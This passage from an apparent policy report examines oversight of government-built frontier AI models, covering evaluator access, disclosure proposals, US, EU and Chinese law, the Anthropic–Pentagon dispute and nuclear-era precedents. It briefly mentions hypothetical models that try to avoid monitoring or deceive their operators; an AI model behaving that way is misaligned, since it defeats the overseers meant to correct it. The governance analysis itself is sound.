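A classified project could give evaluators the same access. Once cleared, they could sit beside the builders, read the model's records and question the staff. Giving them the same right to publish would be much harder. If METR's staff thought that Anthropic had cut too much from a report, they could presumably complain in public and risk losing their access. An evaluator who revealed a classified finding would risk prison. The government could also withdraw a troublesome evaluator's clearance, which might end that person's career in the field.

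Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners suggests a way around this. Examiners keep most of what they learn about a bank confidential, but they have influence because they report to a regulator with power over the bank. Evaluators in a secret project could work similarly if they reported to someone who could stop the project and didn't depend on its success. They could also get permission in advance to publish a short verdict, such as "we had the access we needed, and we disagree with the decision to use this model". An agency would struggle to claim that this verdict revealed a secret, unless the project's existence was secret.

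### What a minimal public report could contain

Charnock and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for what companies should disclose about models they use internally, especially for AI research. Companies would report on the models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. They would publish a general summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

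The proposal highlights four disclosures that would be useful and place little burden on a company. The first four items below adapt them to a state project. The last three are new and address the problem of a shared employer.

- **Worrying behaviour:** what staff watch for, such as attempts to avoid monitoring, and what they do when they find it.
- **Safeguards:** which kinds are in place, such as activity records and human approval.
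- **Human review:** what share of changes to the training process an expert checks, and how.
- **Abilities:** how the model broadly compares with public ones.
- **Testers:** who tested the model, whom they report to and whether they disagreed with the builders.
- **Incidents:** how many serious ones occurred since the last report, and of what type.
- **Secret version:** who received the full report, and roughly how much of it the public version leaves out.

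Most of this would reveal little that is sensitive. A rival state would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that experts had reviewed 85% of changes to the training process, but legislators could tell from a fall to 40% that the project was cutting corners. For years, US intelligence agencies have published estimates of how many foreigners they target under one surveillance law, without naming any of them.

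The item on abilities is the most sensitive. If a government announced that its model was far better at hacking than any commercial model, rivals might speed up their own projects or try harder to steal the model. Charnock and colleagues see a similar danger among companies. If one disclosed that it had moved more computing power to internal use, others could feel pushed to do the same. They suggest that companies tell regulators first and the public after a short delay. A state would probably want a longer delay or keep this item in the secret version.

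Even a confidential report could be useful within the government. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act to survey AI companies every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally. The survey is meant to keep a sudden advance from surprising the government. A secret project in one department could also surprise the others. If the survey included state laboratories, the officials responsible for defending power grids and hospitals would at least know what kinds of attack were possible.

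The hardest part is knowing whether a report is true. Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can't easily check what a company writes about its internal models, but they think companies have little reason to mislead, partly because regulators could later use their published statements against them. An agency, however, could classify the evidence that its statements were wrong. A public report on a secret model would therefore be much more credible if independent evaluators who had seen the full version signed it.

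## Which laws and overseers would bind a state developer

A state project that admits independent evaluators by choice can send them away when their findings become inconvenient. A legal duty to admit them would be harder to drop. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws for developers of frontier models, but lawmakers wrote them mainly with companies in mind, and much of their content wouldn't apply to a government that builds a model for its own use.

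The table shows the position in early December 2026. The last column is an inference from each rule's definitions.

| Rule | Status | Can a public body count as a developer? | Would it reach a model that a government keeps to itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Unclear, and it can't bind federal agencies | Only through a contractor, if the contract allows |
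| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Yes | Not if the model serves only defence, national security or scientific research |
| EU code of practice | Approved in 2025, voluntary | Yes | Only if the public body signs |

### California and New York

SB 53 relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to get a licence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "a very light-touch approach". The law applies to frontier developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

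None of the state-funded models with published figures comes close to the compute threshold. Training Apertus took about a sixteenth of the threshold, and training Genesis-Science-1 will take about as much as Apertus if the earlier estimate is right. A government that trained a frontier model would easily exceed the threshold, since the 10²⁷-operation run in the earlier examples is ten times as large.

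The statute defines a developer as a "person" who trains such a model, and the definition doesn't mention public bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* paraphrases "person" as "entities". California courts often assume that general words like "person" leave out government agencies unless the legislature includes them.

A state law's wording hardly matters for a federal agency, because a US state can't regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky couldn't make federal installations apply for state air pollution permits, even though Congress had told them to meet the state's pollution limits. California would likewise need clear permission from Congress to regulate a model that federal staff trained at a base in San Diego.

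The revenue threshold makes sense for companies because it spares small ones. But a government department gets its money from the legislature and sells little, so it could spend $10 billion a year on AI and still not count as large. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers must publish transparency reports and protect whistleblowers whatever their revenue. Developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. However, the transparency reports are required only when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, according to ZwillGen, another law firm, so a model kept secret would not require one.

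The duty that would matter most for a secret model is to assess the catastrophic risks of using it internally and send California a summary every quarter. Only large developers have this duty. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a state department must review the definitions every year, so they could change. A spending threshold would suit public bodies better, though it still couldn't bind a federal one.

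SB 53 could apply to a state-built model if a large company trained it. OpenAI, for example, is far above the revenue threshold, so it would still have duties under the law when working on a government contract. But the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A contract that forbade the company to tell outsiders anything about a classified model could override the duty to report on it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

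New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers then revised it to follow SB 53 closely, including the revenue threshold. Kwon and Casper note that it still differs from SB 53 by requiring developers to register with the state and report incidents within 72 hours, and by having no whistleblower protections. Officials can learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies use internally. Kwon and Casper also examined the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. Its penalties would apply only when a developer releases a system to outsiders, so they wouldn't cover a model used only internally, whoever built it.

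### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act is much clearer about public bodies. Its definition of a provider includes a "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model and has no revenue threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

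The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it covers a company that builds a system only for an army as well as the army itself. But it doesn't extend to other uses of the same system. If a defence ministry trained a model to plan operations and later let the tax office use it to choose whom to audit, the Act would apply to the tax office's use.

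A second exclusion covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. A European counterpart of Argonne could probably rely on it for a model that only answers physicists' questions.

The position is less certain for ordinary government work, which these exclusions don't cover. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which a ministry using its own model doesn't do in the usual sense. However, the Act's introductory text treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The text makes an exception for purely internal processes that don't affect people's rights and aren't essential to providing a service to others. This exception would probably cover a ministry using its model to sort old files, but not to assess asylum claims.

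The EU's code of practice gives providers a way to show that they comply. Under the code, providers are expected to report how a model has been used, including to develop other models. But Charnock and colleagues found that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. The detailed reports are due when a model goes on the market, according to Kwon and Casper, and providers decide when a change is large enough to require a new assessment. A company may sign the code to reassure customers as well as regulators, but a ministry has no customers and so lacks that reason to sign.

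Revenue also affects the maximum penalty. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit would be about $390 million for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue and €15 million for a public body with no turnover. The latter is small compared with the cost of a frontier model.

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A ministry's internal model would therefore be exempt, as would a company's. Under other laws, government bodies must still stay within their legal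 powers when they handle personal data, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, makes separate rules for military data. Like California and the EU, China puts most of its AI-specific duties on models that outsiders use.

### The October 2024 framework and what replaced it

The rules that bind the US government's own use of AI in national security come mostly from presidents. In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 with a framework that covered AI an agency developed itself as well as AI it bought. The framework prohibited certain uses outright, among them:

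- tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- inferring a person's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

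It also defined high-impact uses, for which agencies had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep a yearly inventory. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements.

President Trump replaced all of this on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to rely mainly on commercial or open-source products, but explicitly permits them to "develop AI technologies internally" where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

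The new memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that staff can monitor and correct a system. Officials had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance".

That last ban only repeats existing law. The old framework went further by forbidding some uses that might otherwise have been legal. For example, no general law stops a commander from estimating casualties with a badly tested model. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies now have little guidance on protecting people's rights. Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), instead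 sees the memorandum as a move towards restraint compared with the administration's hands-off policy of 2025. Both can be right, because the memorandum calls for more testing than Trump's earlier policy and has fewer specific limits than Biden's.

The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a classified annex and a governance policy for AI in national security systems, so some of the detail may be in documents that outsiders haven't seen. The memorandum also states that nobody can enforce it in court. For civilian agencies, separate guidance from the White House budget office still requires testing and impact assessments when an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions about people's rights or safety.

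### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

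Nobody outside the department knows how much the review has restrained it. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or officials had waived it.

The directive would bind a state-built model in only a few of its likely uses. Its review would apply if engineers put the model in a drone that chose its own targets. It probably wouldn't apply if the model gave a commander a list of 200 suggested targets and the commander approved each in ten seconds, because a person would still formally select the targets. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so a model built to break into foreign networks wouldn't need its review.

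The June memorandum ordered an update to the directive by early September and yearly reviews after that. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change American policy on AI in war. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours a modest revision. Congress has limited control because the department can rewrite the directive without a vote, though it must tell the defence committees about changes within 30 days.

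### Who can look inside a classified programme

Rules matter more when someone can check whether officials follow them. In the United States, several overseers have legal access to secret work, but few can stop it.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, the watchdog inside a department | Nearly all the department's records, unless its head blocks the inquiry | Nothing directly; it reports and recommends |
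| Congressional committees | Secret budgets and briefings, though sometimes only a few members attend | A whole programme, if Congress refuses to fund it |
| Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor | Most spending and performance records, but fewer on intelligence | Nothing directly |
| Courts | Evidence in a case that somebody is able to bring | Unlawful actions |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever their own jobs let them see | Nothing directly; they can alert an inspector general or Congress |

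An inspector general could inspect the most thoroughly, because investigators could read the model's test results and question its builders. But the defence secretary can halt an inquiry to protect national security, and Congress then gets notice within 30 days. The president can also remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

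Congress is the strongest overseer because it controls the money. A project that matched OpenAI's research would need about $8 billion a year for chips alone, by the earlier estimate, so it could hardly be hidden from the committees that approve budgets. A cheaper project, such as retraining a company's model to remove its refusals, could easily go unnoticed in a larger budget. For the most sensitive military programmes, the defence secretary can limit reports to the chair and senior minority member of each defence committee. Those members may have no staff who are both cleared for the programme and able to judge an alignment test.

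Auditors could check whether the Energy Department spent its AI money as Congress intended, but they can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

Courts can act only when somebody brings a case, and people rarely know that a secret programme has affected them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared that the government was intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they couldn't show that this was happening or about to happen. Someone who suspected that a secret model had put them on a watchlist would have the same difficulty.

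Whistleblowers may therefore be the most likely source of a warning. Federal law protects intelligence staff and contractors from retaliation if they use approved channels. An employee can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the congressional intelligence committees.

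An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a serious deficiency in an intelligence programme, but not a difference of opinion about policy. An engineer's complaint that managers deleted records of the model deceiving its operators would clearly qualify. If the engineer thinks the model is too risky to use and the managers disagree, the managers could call that a difference of opinion. SB 53's protections wouldn't help much, since an employee who took classified evidence to California officials could go to prison.

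### Suing a government

Lawsuits like those over harm to ChatGPT users would be harder to bring against a government. The US government is immune from suits for damages except where Congress has agreed to them. Since 1946, the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue over negligence by federal employees. Its exceptions include the military's combat activities in wartime, harm suffered in a foreign country, and policy decisions left to officials' judgement.

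The exception for policy judgement is broad. In 1947, fertiliser made under a federal programme exploded in Texas City's harbour and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court ruled in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953) that the government wasn't liable, because officials had used their judgement in planning how to make and ship the fertiliser. By the same reasoning, an agency that decided not to test its model for flattery might be immune even if flattering advice led to a disaster.

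An agency has less protection from lawsuits if it breaks a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family sue over a polio vaccine because officials had allegedly licensed it without receiving required test data. If a regulation required an agency to run a particular test before using a model, skipping the test wouldn't be a policy judgement. Replacing specific requirements with general goals, as the June memorandum did, may therefore make the government harder to sue.

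A successful lawsuit would put less pressure on an agency than on a company. The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't allow punitive damages, and the money usually comes from a general Treasury fund, so the laboratory that caused the harm might not lose any of its budget.

Suing the contractor that built the model might not work either. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter sued its manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards, so that water pressure could hold it shut. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts haven't settled how this applies to a language model, whose behaviour nobody can specify precisely, and that uncertainty might help someone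 suing the contractor.

Secrecy would also make it harder to sue a state developer. After a B-29 bomber crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without showing it to a judge. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment. The records of a classified model would be at least as hard to get, and a court might have to dismiss a case that couldn't go on without them.

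### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that uses a company's model has to accept the company's terms, negotiate different ones or find another supplier. In 2026 this led to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute began.

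The department had been using Claude Gov since March 2025. Its terms allowed far more than Anthropic's commercial ones, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department asked for the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but not those two bans. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

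On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. In March he formally made the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that month that no American company had received it before.

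Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation relied on two different laws. In the California case, the department argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It later dropped most of this argument, because neither side disputed that Anthropic can't access or change a model once the department has deployed it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and gone beyond what the first law allows. Lin pointed out that, the day after the designation, a senior official had written that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

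The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court control over how the military obtains AI during a war. At a May hearing, two judges stressed that AI is unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called it "a fundamental black box". The concern about unpredictability would apply equally to a model the government had built.

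On 25 September, the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a supply chain risk.

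The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and they hadn't decided whether to do so by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they probably will rehear it, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

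### How much a supplier's terms can do

Anthropic's terms were a weak check in practice. The company couldn't see the department's prompts or block a prohibited use, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else. The department also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that none of them had raised the same concerns and that they would never have a veto over the department.

Under the terms, the department still had to ask for what it wanted, and when Anthropic refused, the disagreement became public. Two courts examined the government's reasons, and one published an account of the private emails, all without the need for a whistleblower or an inspector general.

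A state-built model would remove this check. The laboratory that built it would have no separate terms of service, and its director couldn't sue the department over a disagreement about surveillance. Staff could refuse the work or resign, but they couldn't explain why in public if the project was classified. A company that trains a model for the government might still negotiate limits in its contract, but it would have no practical way to enforce them once the government had the weights.

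The June memorandum already weakens suppliers' influence. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable a deployed system or change it without approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, unless the agency grants a waiver of up to a year. A department has good reason to prevent a supplier from switching off a missile defence system, but the second rule also discourages companies from objecting to how a department uses their models.

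### The case for leaving limits to elected officials

The government replies that voters elected the president, not Anthropic's chief executive. Trump wrote that decisions about fighting wars belong to the commander-in-chief and the officials he appoints, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more calmly that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a military can't let the maker of a product it depends on control which lawful uses are allowed.

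Letting a company limit how the military uses its model creates a real problem. A senior Pentagon official said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Nobody would want an officer to have to make that call during a missile attack. And if one company can refuse to help with mass surveillance, another could refuse to help defend an ally because it has factories in the attacking country. Amodei himself accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

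Anthropic was refusing to supply a product for two purposes, and the department could still pursue both with another developer's model. "Veto" would describe this refusal better if only one company had a model good enough for the job.

The argument for elected officials is also stronger for Congress than for the president. Congress hadn't voted for mass surveillance with AI or for lethal autonomous warfare. The executive branch asked for freedom to do anything the law didn't forbid, and Anthropic objected that the law on surveillance was out of date. Limits that a president sets can also disappear quickly, as the October 2024 prohibitions did less than two years later. Congress could settle both questions with a law that would apply to models built by the state or by companies, and that a president couldn't repeal alone.

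## Would a state project be more careful? Arguments, precedents and proposed safeguards

Supporters of a state project expect a government to be more careful than a company because it doesn't have to launch a product before its competitors do. Opponents reply that governments have rivals too, and that secrecy lets them hide their mistakes. No state-built frontier model is publicly known to exist, so nobody can settle the question by examining one. But since the 1940s, US government bodies have managed other dangerous technologies that had few or no customers, and some of those bodies were far more careful than others.

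### The case for a state project

The best-known call for a US project was about speed. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The aim was to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, before China did. The two steps it proposed, long-term contracts for leading AI and data centre companies and priority access to supplies, did not address safety and would have left much of the work to companies.

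The argument from security bears more directly on whether a state project would be more careful. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed over 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that a company might accept this because the government would punish weak security only mildly, while a company that fell behind in the race would lose its power. Much of their evidence comes from anonymous insiders, so outsiders can't check it. Harris and Harris also recommend steps the government could take without a national project. If theft is the main worry, a government could help companies protect their models instead of building its own.

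Other supporters want the public to decide how much risk to accept. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that "oligarchs" shouldn't control such a dangerous technology. According to Ackerman, a bill drafted by Anthropic would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Under public ownership, officials who answer to voters would set such limits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder version in which the government would own half of each large AI company. That would give the public a share of the profits, but the companies would still have customers and competitors, so they would still face market deadlines.

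A government may also find it easier than a company to stop development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that companies have to satisfy shareholders, may run out of cash, and don't pay for all the harm they cause. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US should centralise AI development, but sees a clear advantage in being able to set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake the project.

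That advantage exists only if no other American developer is still competing. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, but notes that people dispute whether this is feasible. If companies kept training frontier models, a state project would have to compete with them as well as with China.

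### The case against

A national project could worsen competition between countries. Belfield expects other states to fear that the country that owns it will use advanced AI against them. They might respond by racing, which would give both sides a reason to cut corners on safety, or by threatening force. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress.

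Recent events support this worry. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown to give companies more time to evaluate new models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rejected the idea and said that "the risk of not being first is high" (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). The company leaders may have had selfish motives, since a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead.

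Opponents also worry about concentrated power. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the US president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and finds it dangerous in both cases that so much depends on one person. A state project would put the president in charge of the model too. Harris and Harris share the concern and want controls "analogous to the nuclear chain of command", so that no single person could use the technology unchecked. But the nuclear chain of command doesn't prevent that, as Gibbons points out. It ensures that only the president can order a launch, but it doesn't let anyone stop the president from doing so.

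In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as partial stakes. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas officials would have to pick which firms and technical approaches to support. He would deal with the risks through broad taxes and general regulation. This is a strong argument against taking over the industry, but it applies less to a government that builds one model for its own use and leaves the companies alone.

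### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes a third option, a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading AI companies. It would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which several countries shared the costs and an American company led the work. Allies could contribute money, energy and researchers, and they already control essential parts of the chip supply chain, such as TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The partners would start with a pilot project and expand it gradually.

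Belfield ranks three kinds of project on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe: deploys only well-tested, aligned AI | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: avoids harmful races | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: avoids provoking conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by its owner | 2 | 3 | 1 |
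| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, presented as a contribution to a debate. The answer depends heavily on which danger seems worst, since the national project ranks above the private one on security and safety but below it on races, conflict and misuse. The safety ranking is the least certain, because a project that provokes a race may not take the time to test its models. An allied project would also face pressure to hurry if its members agreed that they had to beat China. It would need several governments to agree before it could start, and the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

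### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run the country's nuclear programme, including its weapons. In 1954, Congress also gave the AEC the jobs of helping private companies develop nuclear power and making sure that their plants were safe.

These jobs came into conflict. In 1964 and 1965, experts working for the AEC updated an earlier study of the worst possible reactor accident and estimated that such an accident could kill 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The AEC withheld the update until 1973, when it released the documents under threat of a lawsuit. In 1970 and 1971, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core in tests on a small model reactor in Idaho. Public hearings on the problem began in 1972, and experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted its safety rules.

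Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. In January 1975, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began regulating civilian plants, and another agency, later made part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons.

Separating the two jobs wasn't enough to make the regulator strict. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission criticised the NRC for paying too much attention to licensing plants and too little to how companies ran them. A president can also weaken the separation. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed a commissioner whose term had four years left.

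### The weapons plants and their safety board

The 1974 reform left out the factories that made plutonium and other nuclear weapons parts for the US military, their only customer. The Department of Energy and its predecessors ran these plants through contractors, set their production targets and judged their safety.

In December 1949, staff at the Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment. That was several hundred times as much as escaped from Three Mile Island. People living downwind didn't find out until 1986. At Rocky Flats in Colorado, plutonium caught fire in 1957 and again in 1969. FBI agents raided the plant in 1989, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Cleaning up the weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

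In 1988, after safety problems had stopped the reactors at the Savannah River plant, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five experts in nuclear safety, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Department of Energy has to give the board access to its sites and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them.

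The board has had some success without the power to give orders. In 1994, it warned that leftover plutonium and other materials were in dangerous forms, and the department began a large programme to stabilise them. But the board didn't prevent an accident in 2014, when a badly packed drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in New Mexico, which then closed for nearly three years. In 2018, the department restricted the board's access to some sites and information, until Congress strengthened the board's rights in 2019.

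### Naval Reactors

The Naval Reactors office has supervised the US Navy's nuclear propulsion since the late 1940s. Its first submarine, *Nautilus*, sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. By the Navy's account, its ships have since accumulated over 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Outsiders can't inspect all the records, but the ships visit ports around the world, where a large release of radiation would be hard to hide.

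The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, *Thresher* and *Scorpion*, with a total of 228 people on board. It doesn't blame a reactor accident for either loss, but its inquiry concluded that a leak had probably shut down *Thresher*'s reactor, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface.

Admiral Hyman Rickover led Naval Reactors for more than three decades. He personally interviewed officers before they could serve on nuclear ships, and his representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported directly to him. The office is responsible for a reactor from design to disposal, so it can't pass problems on to somebody else. When Rickover left in 1982, President Reagan set the director's term at eight years, and Congress later wrote the arrangement into law. Naval Reactors has also asked civilian nuclear regulators to review its designs, although it doesn't need their permission.

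Other military reactor programmes had much worse safety records than the US Navy's. SL-1, an experimental US Army reactor, exploded in January 1961 and killed its three operators. Later that year, a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight crew members died of radiation exposure within weeks. In 1985, another Soviet submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling and killed ten people. These programmes had no commercial customers either, so the absence of customers can't explain the Navy's record.

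### The NSA's stolen hacking tools

The NSA breaks into foreign computers, but it is also responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive networks. When it finds a flaw in common software, these jobs conflict. It can tell the manufacturer, which makes everyone safer, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying.

One NSA tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows, and the agency reportedly used it for more than five years. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

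Many people hadn't installed the fix. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, NotPetya used EternalBlue to spread through the networks of companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House estimated that NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

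The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators found that one NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had taken home huge amounts of secret material over about 20 years despite guards and security clearances, but prosecutors never accused him of giving it to the group. The case also shows that harm can continue after a theft. Microsoft could fix the flaw, but no update can disable a stolen AI model.

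### Why their records differ

The table compares the pressures on each organisation. Its entries are interpretations of the history.

| | Main reason to take risks | Who would suffer most from a failure | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | It wanted nuclear power to succeed | People living near the plants | Weak until the lawsuits and hearings of the 1970s |
| Weapons plants before 1988 | Production targets | Workers and neighbours | Very few |
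| Naval Reactors | The Navy wanted more ships | Its own crews | Expert reviews that it could reject |
| NSA | Secret flaws were useful for spying | Anyone with an unprotected computer | A secret White House process |

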